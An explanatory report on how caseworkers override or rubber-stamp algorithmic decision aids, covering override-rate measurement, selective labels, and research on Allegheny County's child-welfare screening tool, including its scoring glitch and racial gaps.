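# Caseworker discretion, overrides and rubber-stamping with algorithmic decision aids

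## Caseworkers, decision aids and what counts as an override

Public agencies decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect, which jobseekers should get intensive help, whose benefit payments to check for fraud and which claims to refuse. Many now give the official handling the case a decision aid, which is software that produces a score, category, recommendation or draft, while the official formally decides. Researchers ask how often officials depart from what the software proposes, whether the departures improve decisions, and when the official's approval adds nothing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact, though the count covers uses of every kind, not only aids to decisions about people.

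### Street-level bureaucracy

Research on these officials predates the software. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, used the term street-level bureaucrats for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. The term covers teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and welfare clerks. His central claim was that their individual decisions, added together, become the agency's policy, whatever the legislature wrote. For example, a family on a waiting list experiences housing policy through whether a clerk finds its file.

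This account depends heavily on caseloads. A legal services lawyer of the 1970s might have had 80 to 100 clients and been working actively for a dozen of them. One observer of a criminal court found that 72 per cent of its cases took a minute or less. Lipsky thought more staff would not solve the problem, because demand for a free public service tends to rise until it absorbs whatever the agency can supply. Rules do not solve it either. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that clerks could apply them only selectively, and the goals behind them (supporting people's incomes and reducing their dependency) conflicted. Officials therefore invent shortcuts, sorting clients into types and attending to some files while leaving others.

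Attempts to abolish this latitude tend to fail, as the Boston Housing Authority's "1-2-3 rule" did in Lipsky's account. The authority adopted the rule in December 1968 to integrate its housing projects racially. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused them all went to the bottom of the list. Staff who wanted to look after elderly white tenants told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, mislaid other people's files and did not report vacancies. Almost none of this would have appeared in a count of departures from the rule, because staff mostly changed the information the rule was applied to. The same can happen wherever caseworkers enter the facts that software scores.

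The Boston episode illustrates one of two long-standing worries about discretion, that it leads to inconsistency and favouritism. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research on immigration, social security and food inspection in which decisions varied without good reason, both between officials and for the same official over time. The other worry is that removing discretion loses officials' knowledge of the individual case. Lipsky's example is the US veterans' hospitals, which for a long time could not treat outpatients unless they expected to admit them. Doctors apparently listed patients for admission without meaning to admit them, because the patients needed treatment but not a bed.

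*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, treats the software's prediction as depending only on recorded characteristics, X. The judge's prediction depends on X, on relevant facts that nobody recorded, U, and on noise, ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Removing the judge removes both U and ε. An agency that installs a decision aid but leaves the final decision to a person hopes to keep U while reducing ε.

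Lipsky's theory does not predict whether that will work. On his account, street-level bureaucrats guard their autonomy against managers, which is a reason to expect them to resist a recommendation. But they also have many cases to get through, and a recommendation gives them a ready-made shortcut.

### From a score to a draft

Decision aids leave officials different amounts to decide, and a risk score leaves the most. It is a number or band that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a later event, such as a child's removal from home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score from 1 to 20 and must still decide what a 14 warrants. Strictly, a score alone recommends no action that a worker could override, so a researcher who reports an override rate for one has added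 a cut-off.

When a decision aid shows the caseworker a category, such as "high risk" or "group 3", someone at the agency or the vendor has already chosen the cut-offs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that this choice is normative. Whether a 20, 35 or 45 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a missed offence, which data cannot settle. A caseworker who sees only the label may not know that anyone made the choice.

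A default goes further, because it takes effect unless the official acts to change it. Allegheny's system has something close to this for referrals where the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, which the screen labels "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, staff can and do screen out these calls, but they need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation and none to open one.

Among decision aids, a drafted decision settles the most for the caseworker. Software writes a proposed determination, with findings and reasons, for an official to edit and sign. A caseworker with a score has to find her own reasons for a refusal, whereas a draft supplies the reasons and a selection of facts that support them. If she disagrees with the draft, she has to write the alternative herself.

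### What the terms mean

An override is a final decision that differs from what the decision aid recommended or set as the default. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the aid made a recommendation. Some studies call it the deviation rate, and others report its complement, the concurrence rate, so a 4 per cent override rate in one paper and a 96 per cent concurrence rate in another may describe the same behaviour. Only the outcome counts, so an official who rereads the whole file and agrees with the software has not overridden it. An official who rewrites every paragraph of a draft but lets the refusal stand has not overridden it either.

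Rubber-stamping is when an official approves what the software proposes without a check that could have changed the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) attributes it to a lack of time, context or skills to decide the individual case, and adds that some people may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

Rubber-stamping can occur without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. An official with four minutes per file may distrust the software and sign anyway, and training about cognitive bias will not give her more time. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the official misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The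 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so a result from a cockpit may not apply to a benefits office.

De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a tool, with algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They also warn against inferring either from a worker's compliance alone. A hotline worker may believe the score completely and still not send an investigator because one visited the family recently.

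Selective adherence is harder to spot than either. It means following a machine's advice mainly when it matches what the official already believes, including stereotypes. A caseworker might accept every high-risk flag on families from one neighbourhood without checking and look carefully at the flags on everybody else, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

### Why the rate alone proves little

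An override rate can establish little. Suppose, for example, that software proposes refusal in 100 files, and that an officer working without it would have refused 90 and granted 10.

If the officer now works with the software and overrides it 10 per cent of the time, she grants 10 files. These may be the same 10 she would have granted anyway, in which case the software has had no influence. In principle they could be 10 different files, though it is hard to see why a proposal to refuse would make anyone grant. A manager who took the 10 per cent as proof of independent scrutiny might be right, but in that case the software's proposals only matched her own judgment on the other 90 files.

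Now suppose the override rate is 2 per cent. She grants two files where she would have granted ten without the aid, so at least eight applicants are refused a benefit they would otherwise have got. That is substantial influence, but we can infer it only because we know she would have refused 90 files unaided. If she would have refused 98, the same override rate would again be consistent with no influence.

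Neither figure shows whether the changes were right. The override rate is 2 per cent whether the software caught eight people with undeclared income whom the officer used to miss, or used an out-of-date income record and caused eight eligible people to lose their money.

A single override rate for grants and refusals also obscures which way staff changed the decisions. In another invented example, the software proposes 900 grants and 100 refusals, and staff override 20 of these 1,000 proposals, a rate of 2 per cent. If all 20 were proposed refusals, staff granted a fifth of the applications that the software would have refused. If all 20 were proposed grants, staff refused 20 more applicants and upheld all 100 proposed refusals.

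A target for the override rate would therefore be a poor safeguard. A high rate may reflect alert staff, a bad tool or prejudice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate does not in itself show good oversight, and recommends that agencies also examine reasons for rejection, time spent on review and a qualitative sample of cases. Researchers disagree about how well people choose when to override. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, interprets the evidence as showing that people with real freedom to depart from an algorithm typically do so in the wrong cases, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

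### The selective labels problem

Settling that disagreement for any one agency requires comparing the results of its officials' decisions with the algorithm-alone counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if officials had followed every recommendation. This is difficult because the officials' decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit files for a fraud check. Officers drop 300 and investigate the other 700, finding wrongful claims in 140, or 20 per cent. Because nobody investigated the 300 dropped files, the data can't show how many wrongful claims the overrides let through. If the dropped files resemble the others, the number is about 60. But officers presumably had reasons for dropping them. If they recognised households whose odd-looking records had an innocent explanation, the 300 might contain only six wrongful claims, and the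 overrides spared 294 households a pointless investigation.

The selective labels problem arises when researchers see outcomes only for cases that officials decided one way, which biases comparisons between people and software. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate with data collected under the system one hopes to improve.

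*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy when cases are spread over several decision-makers. If files reach officers more or less by chance, and one officer drops 10 per cent of them while another drops 40, the first officer's investigations give some idea of what was in the files the second one dropped. Researchers have applied a method for selective labels to Swedish employment officers. The problem is harder when the official knew something the database does not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial results for that situation, and reaches a single estimate by assuming, among other things, that the official's choice was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded data. That assumption is awkward for caseworkers because it rules out U,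 the unrecorded knowledge that was the reason for keeping them.

To show whether human review improves decisions, a study therefore needs three things: the recommendation, the decision the official would have made unaided, and the later outcome. The recommendation has to be the one on the screen at the time. In Allegheny, a technical fault meant that some workers saw scores different from those the model should have produced. For the unaided decision, researchers can use cases that the software happened to miss, or records from before it arrived, though other things may also have changed since then. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county where, for technical reasons, staff could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

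The outcome is often the hardest of the three to get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk assessment for their review partly because a missed court date or a new offence gives a comparatively clear benchmark, which the legal correctness of a decision does not. Disability benefit claims have no such benchmark, because no later event reveals whether the claimant met the legal test. Successful appeals are some evidence, but they come only from people who appealed. *Just AI Governance* notes that others may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them.

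## Allegheny County: how often the child-welfare score was overridden

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing a risk score to its child-welfare hotline staff in August 2016. It has since let researchers analyse its records and observe its staff, which few agencies do. The researchers have published four different override rates, ranging from about 25 per cent to 39 per cent, for the same tool over much the same months.

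### From a phone call to a score

When someone such as a teacher or relative calls the hotline with a concern about a child, a call screener takes the details. State law determines how much choice the county has in responding. Staff must send allegations of physical or sexual abuse to an investigator. They have discretion over "general protective services" reports, which cover neglect, a parent's drug use and similar concerns, and can screen them in for investigation or screen them out. These reports made up 79 per cent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

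The screener looks up everyone named in the report. The county links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail, mental health services and drug treatment, and staff can read them in the ClientView program. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation of the tool's launch, reports that a search took most screeners 10 to 15 minutes, and sometimes an hour or more if the family had a long history. Before the launch, some screeners ran a search for nearly every report and others for fewer than half.

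The screener then rates the risk to the child and the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3, before running the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool therefore can't influence these ratings, though the screener may still recommend something different afterwards.

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) helped to develop the first version of the model and describe it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It uses 71 facts, which the team chose from about 800 in the county's records, to estimate the chance that the child will go into foster care within two years if the county investigates. Because of the selective labels problem, the team could learn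 this outcome only from children whom the county had investigated, so they used 46,503 records of investigated reports made between April 2010 and July 2014.

The tool's developers chose to predict removal from home partly because it is easy to observe and a reasonable proxy for severe maltreatment. They also wanted an outcome that hotline staff do not decide. If the model had predicted which calls get investigated, staff who followed the score would have made its predictions come true.

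The software converts the probability into a rank from 1 to 20, where each step holds 5 per cent of the children in the development data. The steps cover unequal ranges of risk, so two calls that both score 19 can differ more in risk than a 6 and a 10. If a report involves several children, the screen shows the highest score among them. The first version also estimated the chance of another report about the child if the hotline dropped this one, and displayed the higher of the two scores. But only a removal score of 18 or more produced the "mandatory screen-in" label, so a screener could see a 19 without the label.

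The screener recommends a decision and a supervisor makes it. To screen out a flagged call, the supervisor must use an override procedure. If the call goes forward, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services report *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024). Researchers can therefore check the hotline's decision against the investigator's conclusion, which the score has not directly influenced.

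### How the thresholds and the display changed

In its first four months, the software produced a score only if a child named in the call already had a county record. Babies often had none, even when their parents had a long history with the department. From December 2016, a record for any adult named in the call was enough. Some of the studies below leave out the opening months because of this change.

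Early on, the screen showed the score on a picture of a thermometer. Of the 18 screeners who answered Hornby Zeller Associates' survey in spring 2017, 38 per cent had no opinion of the thermometer, and most of the others thought it helped little or not at all.

When the developers rebuilt the model in 2017, they decided to lower the threshold for a mandatory screen-in from 18 to 16, which would have flagged the riskiest quarter of cases. The department's 2024 summary lists the threshold as 18, so either the county never made that change or it changed back. Later versions stopped predicting whether a family would be reported again, because families get reported again for many reasons besides serious abuse. In 2018 the county removed welfare-benefit records from the model and added broad categories of allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", because staff wanted the score to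 reflect what the caller had alleged.

By April 2024 the tool set defaults for both high and low scores. If the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, the screen showed "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselected an investigation. If the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven, the screen showed "low-risk protocol" and the software preselected a screen-out. Supervisors could change either default, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that they did so regularly, without giving a rate. For all other calls, the screen still showed a number. The labels give staff less information than the scores did, since a screener who sees "high-risk protocol" cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

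When the department published that summary in April 2024, it was using the tool and planning new training for it. The summary is too old to show whether the hotline still uses the score in October 2026.

### Four override rates

In a footnote to its 2019 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave a concurrence rate of 61 per cent for calls that the software had marked for automatic screen-in between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018, which means staff overrode 39 per cent. The department's 2024 summary does not mention this figure and cites earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that supervisors were overriding "nearly 1 in 4" mandatory screen-ins.

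Two more studies of the same hotline found rates in between. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66 per cent of the calls flagged for mandatory screen-in between August 2016 and December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, counted 1,494 flagged calls between December 2016 and July 2018. Staff screened in 63 per cent of them and screened out the other 550 or so.

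| Source | Period | Flagged calls counted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | From August 2016; end date not given | Not stated; their chart includes families with open cases | Nearly 25% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Those where staff had a choice | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 1,494 where staff had a choice | 37% |
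| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | All marked for automatic screen-in; exclusions not stated | 39% |

The dates explain little of the gap between a quarter and 39 per cent. The first two studies must overlap heavily, since Chouldechova and colleagues published early in 2018, yet one reports a quarter and the other a third.

The different denominators probably explain more of the gap. When a call concerns a family that the county is already investigating, hotline staff have no screening decision to make. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Cheng and Chouldechova removed such calls. Chouldechova and colleagues kept them in their chart of screening decisions on 11,157 referrals, as a separate category called "already active". If they also kept them when calculating the override rate, the rate would be lower, because an already active case can never be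 an override. De-Arteaga and colleagues dropped 19 per cent of their remaining records for this reason. Putting the same share back would lower their 34 per cent to about 28, and the rate would fall further if high-scoring families have open cases more often than others, as they presumably do. This is a fairly good guess, but Chouldechova and colleagues do not say how they calculated their fraction, and the county does not say which calls it left out of its own.

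The best estimate is that staff overrode somewhat more than a third of the mandatory flags on calls where they had a choice. That is a high rate for flags labelled "mandatory", and it is evidence that staff at this hotline were not simply rubber-stamping the score in those years.

That rate does not show how much the flag influenced staff, which De-Arteaga and colleagues estimated using calls from the 19 months before the launch. They calculated which of those calls the model would have flagged, and found that staff had screened in 58 per cent of them. After the launch, staff screened in 71 per cent of such calls. (This is higher than the 66 per cent above because a software fault, described below, meant that the screen did not always flag the right calls.) So of every 100 calls that met the model's rule for a flag, staff would have investigated about 58 without the tool and investigated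 13 more with it.

Even the 13 may overstate the score's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the whole increase to the tool because the county's policies did not appear to change at the time. But the county's 2019 summary lists several changes introduced with the tool. Screeners, who had previously only gathered facts for supervisors, began making recommendations. The county also lowered, from seven to four, the age below which a child in the household triggered a preliminary home visit.

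The agency investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. Extra visits to high-scoring families therefore meant fewer visits to others. Staff also went against low scores. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they screened in more than a quarter of calls at every score, including the lowest. Screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score. The override rate also varied between supervisors, so a family's chance of a visit depended partly on which supervisor was on shift.

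### The glitch that displayed wrong scores

The most quoted evidence on whether these departures were sensible comes from a technical fault. While the tool was running, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with several earlier referrals could be scored as having none. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019 and the screeners did not know about it.

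This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues two numbers for each call, the displayed score and the score the model should have produced. They limited the analysis to calls that had a score and left staff a choice. Including the pre-launch comparison period, this came to 11,802 referrals involving 27,575 child records. They tested whether staff followed the displayed score blindly. If so, among calls with the same displayed score, it should have made no difference to staff decisions whether that score was right.

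Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff also overrode some mistaken flags. They screened in 57 per cent of the calls wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory. Across the whole range of scores, their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one.

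The investigators' conclusions supported the hotline's decisions. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Their judgment was not entirely independent of the hotline's, because they could read much of the same family history that the fault had hidden from the model.

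De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and that agencies should leave them the authority to correct those mistakes. Their result holds, but it is narrower than this conclusion suggests.

Most of the errors were small. Displayed scores were usually equal or close to the correct ones, and for the longest-serving screeners the average was 13.5 instead of 14.6. A call that wrongly carried the mandatory flag may have had a correct score of 17, and in that case investigating it would not have been a serious mistake. A score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the study cannot show whether staff noticed when a correctly calculated score misjudged a child.

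Staff were also well placed to spot this fault. The zeros affected the score's calculation but not ClientView, which still showed the family's true history. A screener who looked there would find, say, an earlier foster placement that the score had ignored. An error in the underlying record would have both distorted the score and misled the screener. However, the screeners' own accounts suggest that they varied in how often they searched.

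My biggest reservation, which would apply even if the errors had been large, is that the pattern De-Arteaga and colleagues found does not show that screeners detected errors in the score. A screener who never saw the score, but read ClientView and listened to the caller, would produce the same pattern, because her decisions and the correct score would both draw on the correct records. The shift in decisions after the launch shows that staff did not ignore the score altogether. But Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that, for calls with the same recorded characteristics, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with only a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of investigation. On that evidence, the pattern is better explained by staff giving the score little weight than by their detecting errors in it.

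Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low but poor at spotting scores that were too high, so human review did much less to protect families from needless investigations. With other characteristics held constant, Cheng and Chouldechova found that an underestimate raised the chance of investigation by about 12 percentage points relative to a correct display of the same score, while an overestimate lowered it by less than 4. They suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger, and that overestimates are harder to recognise. The nature of the fault may also have contributed, because screeners could find a risk in the records that a zero had hidden, but to spot a score that was too high they had to notice that nothing in the file justified it.

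### Whether experience mattered

De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that the screeners in their study had learned to read the records before the score existed, and wondered whether people who started later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova followed this up using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the score's launch, 16 juniors, who started after the launch and had handled at least 300, and 49 temporary or occasional staff.

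The seniors screened in more calls at every score. The juniors' decisions followed the score more closely, with each point adding 1.1 percentage points to the chance of investigation, compared with 0.8 for the seniors. This fits the worry that people who have never done the job unaided will rely on the software, though the difference is small. Supervisors may also have given seniors the more troubling calls for reasons the data do not capture.

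The glitch seemed to affect decisions similarly whether the screener was senior, junior or temporary. For calls without a mandatory flag, an underestimated score raised the chance of investigation by 14 to 15 percentage points in all three groups. For flagged calls, supervisors were slightly more likely to drop a case with an overestimated score when a senior screener had handled it, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

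I would not take this as proof that newcomers can catch errors as well as veterans. The data record the supervisor's final decision, and supervisors tended to be experienced. All four supervisors interviewed in the study described next had at least five years in the post. A veteran supervisor may have been correcting what a new screener missed. Cheng and Chouldechova make no claim about whether either group's decisions were better for children, because they had no reliable measure of maltreatment. They recommend that agencies with high staff turnover find ways to preserve the knowledge of people who have worked without the tool.

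### Why staff agreed or disagreed

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline, and watched most of them work, after the tool had been in use for about five years. Their paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, is the best account of what an override at this hotline consisted of, although the sample is small and they saw only 21 recommendations or decisions that involved the score.

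When screeners overrode the score, they mostly relied on what they knew about the allegation. In one case the score was high largely because the records included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but staff screened the call in because the caller described a visiting relative whose presence worried them. The model had no information about the visit. Screeners also learned to recognise "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each new report can raise the score, and one screener said that eventually the answer will be to investigate whatever the complaint.

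Human reviewers can add knowledge that isn't in the records, but staff also overrode the score for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. The score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, while staff saw their job as deciding whether the child was safe now. A supervisor could accept that a truant 15-year-old with a long history in the system might well end up in care and still see no reason to send an investigator about missed school. Management and staff had long disagreed about which of these questions the hotline should answer.

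Staff knew little about how the model worked. The county publishes technical documents about it, but the people running the tool deliberately gave screeners few details because they feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out themselves by betting on scores before running them, and by running the same report with and without a particular relative. They got some things right, such as that repeat referrals raise the score. But they also believed that more people on a report always raised it, when more children actually lowered it. One supervisor reran a case without knowingly changing anything, and the score fell from 14 to 7.

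The secrecy did not fully prevent manipulation either. One participant, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly. As with the Boston housing clerks, an override rate would miss this, because a call is never flagged if entering fewer allegations keeps its score at 17.

But staff also felt pressure not to override the tool. They knew that the county's analytics team held monthly meetings where it discussed how often staff had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but in some months they felt they had exceeded it. One supervisor described walking a screener through a flagged call that raised no safety concerns, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes went along with a high score against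 their own judgment.

The work involved in an override also encouraged supervisors to agree with the tool. They must write an explanation to reject a mandatory flag but not to accept one. The designers meant this to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious. The hotline handles more than 80 intake decisions a day, so even a short form is a reason to agree. The two supervisors the researchers observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes per decision, after the screener had done the groundwork.

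Accepting the flag burdens both the family, who are investigated, and the caseworker who has to investigate them. Caseworkers sometimes complained to supervisors about assignments they thought were pointless. Supervisors found these assignments hard to defend because caseworkers could not see the score that had prompted them. One screener guessed that following the score every time would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers.

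Staff did not trust the score much, so none of this is automation bias. In the spring 2017 survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, only half the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 83 per cent thought that scores seemed inaccurate at least occasionally. The glitch was distorting scores at the time, so some of these doubts may have been well founded. Staff could send comments through the tool, but those who did told Kawakami and colleagues that they got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right, and several had stopped sending them.

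In its 2024 summary, the department promises better training and individual feedback to screeners on overrides that improved or weakened decisions. That could help if the county also tells screeners when they were right to override. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the score less often, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they had given up on changing it. If so, today's concurrence rate would probably be higher than the 61 per cent of 2018, but the rise would not by itself mean that the score had improved.

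## Allegheny County: racial gaps with and without human overrides

About 13.5 per cent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of the reports to its child-welfare hotline involve a Black child. Staff have investigated those reports more often than reports about white children. Before the county introduced its risk score in August 2016, the difference was about 11 percentage points, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The score does not use race as an input.

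Some researchers credit the hotline's staff with narrowing this gap, and others credit the software. They disagree mostly because they made different comparisons. The first group compared the staff's decisions with those the software would have made on its own, while the second compared the staff's decisions before and after the launch.

### The software alone, and staff who could overrule it

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated what would have happened if the software had decided every discretionary call from August 2016 to mid-2018, with every child it labelled high risk being investigated. Staff would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 points. In practice, staff could overrule the score, and they investigated 62 per cent of Black children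 and 53 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

Shortly before the paper's conference presentation, county employees told the researchers that the department used different data for its own analysis. The researchers' data could count one child as several, and lacked the variable that the county used to identify families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on corrected data. The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the racial gap was still smaller in staff decisions than under the software alone. Following the software alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

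The simulated software also investigates 58 per cent of all children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent of the Black and white children. This looser cut-off could explain part of the software's wider gap. But if the software had investigated only the calls it marked as mandatory, it would still have picked 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a wider gap than the staff's.

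In a longer version of their study of the software fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the software would select only as many calls for investigation as staff did. They used 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017, and compared calls involving a Black child with all the rest. The software alone would have selected 66 per cent of the calls involving a Black child and 51 per cent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points. The gap between poor neighbourhoods and elsewhere was also smaller when staff decided. They investigated 58 per cent of calls from poor neighbourhoods and 57 per cent of calls from elsewhere, whereas the software alone would have selected 65 and 54 per cent.

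De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference by race in how staff responded to a higher score, and attributed the smaller racial gap to other factors staff considered. In a 2022 blog post about the Cheng study, GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. A prison term "10 years ago has nothing to do with what's going on today", the worker said. If Black parents in the county more often have old records of this kind, ignoring those records narrows the gap, whether or not the worker is thinking about race.

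A smaller gap does not show that staff judged families better, though. Supervisors who tossed a coin for each call would also have investigated Black and white families at the same rate. Whether staff did more than dilute the score depends on whether their decisions were also more accurate, and the evidence on that did not hold up. In the original analysis, the software alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. In the rerun the order reversed, with 48.4 per cent for the software and 50.4 for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. They add that staff were never trying to predict those outcomes, so it is unfair to score them on that basis.

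The comparison also reverses among families with the same score. Software deciding alone would, by construction, treat them identically. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, before the launch, staff were 6.4 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score and similar allegations. People who trust the score will see this gap as staff bias, while those who think jail and welfare records exaggerate the danger in Black families will see the software's much wider overall gap as the bias. Comparing investigation rates cannot show who is right.

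The Cheng simulation helps isolate what human decision-makers contribute, although Rittenhouse and colleagues rightly call it "purely theoretical" because the county never designed the tool to work without people. Advocates quoted in a news investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center worry that other agencies will use similar tools with little or no human involvement.

### Staff before the tool, and staff with it

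Two of the studies above found that the racial gap in investigation rates barely changed after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 68 per cent of calls about Black children and 59 per cent of calls about other children before the launch, and 62 and 53 per cent after it, a gap of 9 points both times. In the rerun by Stapleton and colleagues, the gap went from 7.8 points to 7.1.

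Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the gap between Black and white families clearly narrowed after August 2016. They attributed the change to the tool, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. For removals from home, they also compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score. If the removal gap narrowed after neglect reports but not after abuse reports, something specific to neglect reports, such as the tool, probably caused it.

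The county's preferred figures come from a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and that the removal gap among investigated families fell from 4.3 to 1.2. The comparison with unaffected referrals can support only the removal figure, although the county describes it as if it supported both. Staff investigate all abuse reports both before and after the launch, so there is no investigation gap to compare.

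The version that the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published in July 2026 reports more modest results. It covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic. Across all referrals, the investigation gap fell 3.3 points from 10.9, or 31 per cent. For scores of 18 to 20, it fell 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. The draft had reported 83 per cent for a narrower band of the highest scores. The removal gap fell 1.7 points, or 48 per cent, which is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

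The removal figure changed partly because the method improved. The draft's main removal figures covered only families whom staff had investigated. If the tool leads staff to investigate more Black families with little prospect of removal, the removal rate among investigated families falls even if just as many children are removed. The draft gave this as one possible explanation. The 2026 version avoids this distortion by relying on removals among all reported families, investigated or not, which the draft had treated as a secondary measure.

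The table shows the gap in investigation rates, in percentage points, between calls or children classed as Black and the comparison group.

| Study | Period | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | January 2015 to December 2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | To mid-2018 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | January 2015 to mid-2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
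| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2026 | January 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

The finding that staff kept the racial gap far below the software's is compatible with the finding that the software helped staff narrow their own gap. The first compares staff who had the tool with the software alone, and the second compares staff before and after they got the tool. Replacing unaided staff with the software alone would probably have widened the overall gap. Giving staff the score while letting them overrule it did not widen the gap, and may have narrowed it.

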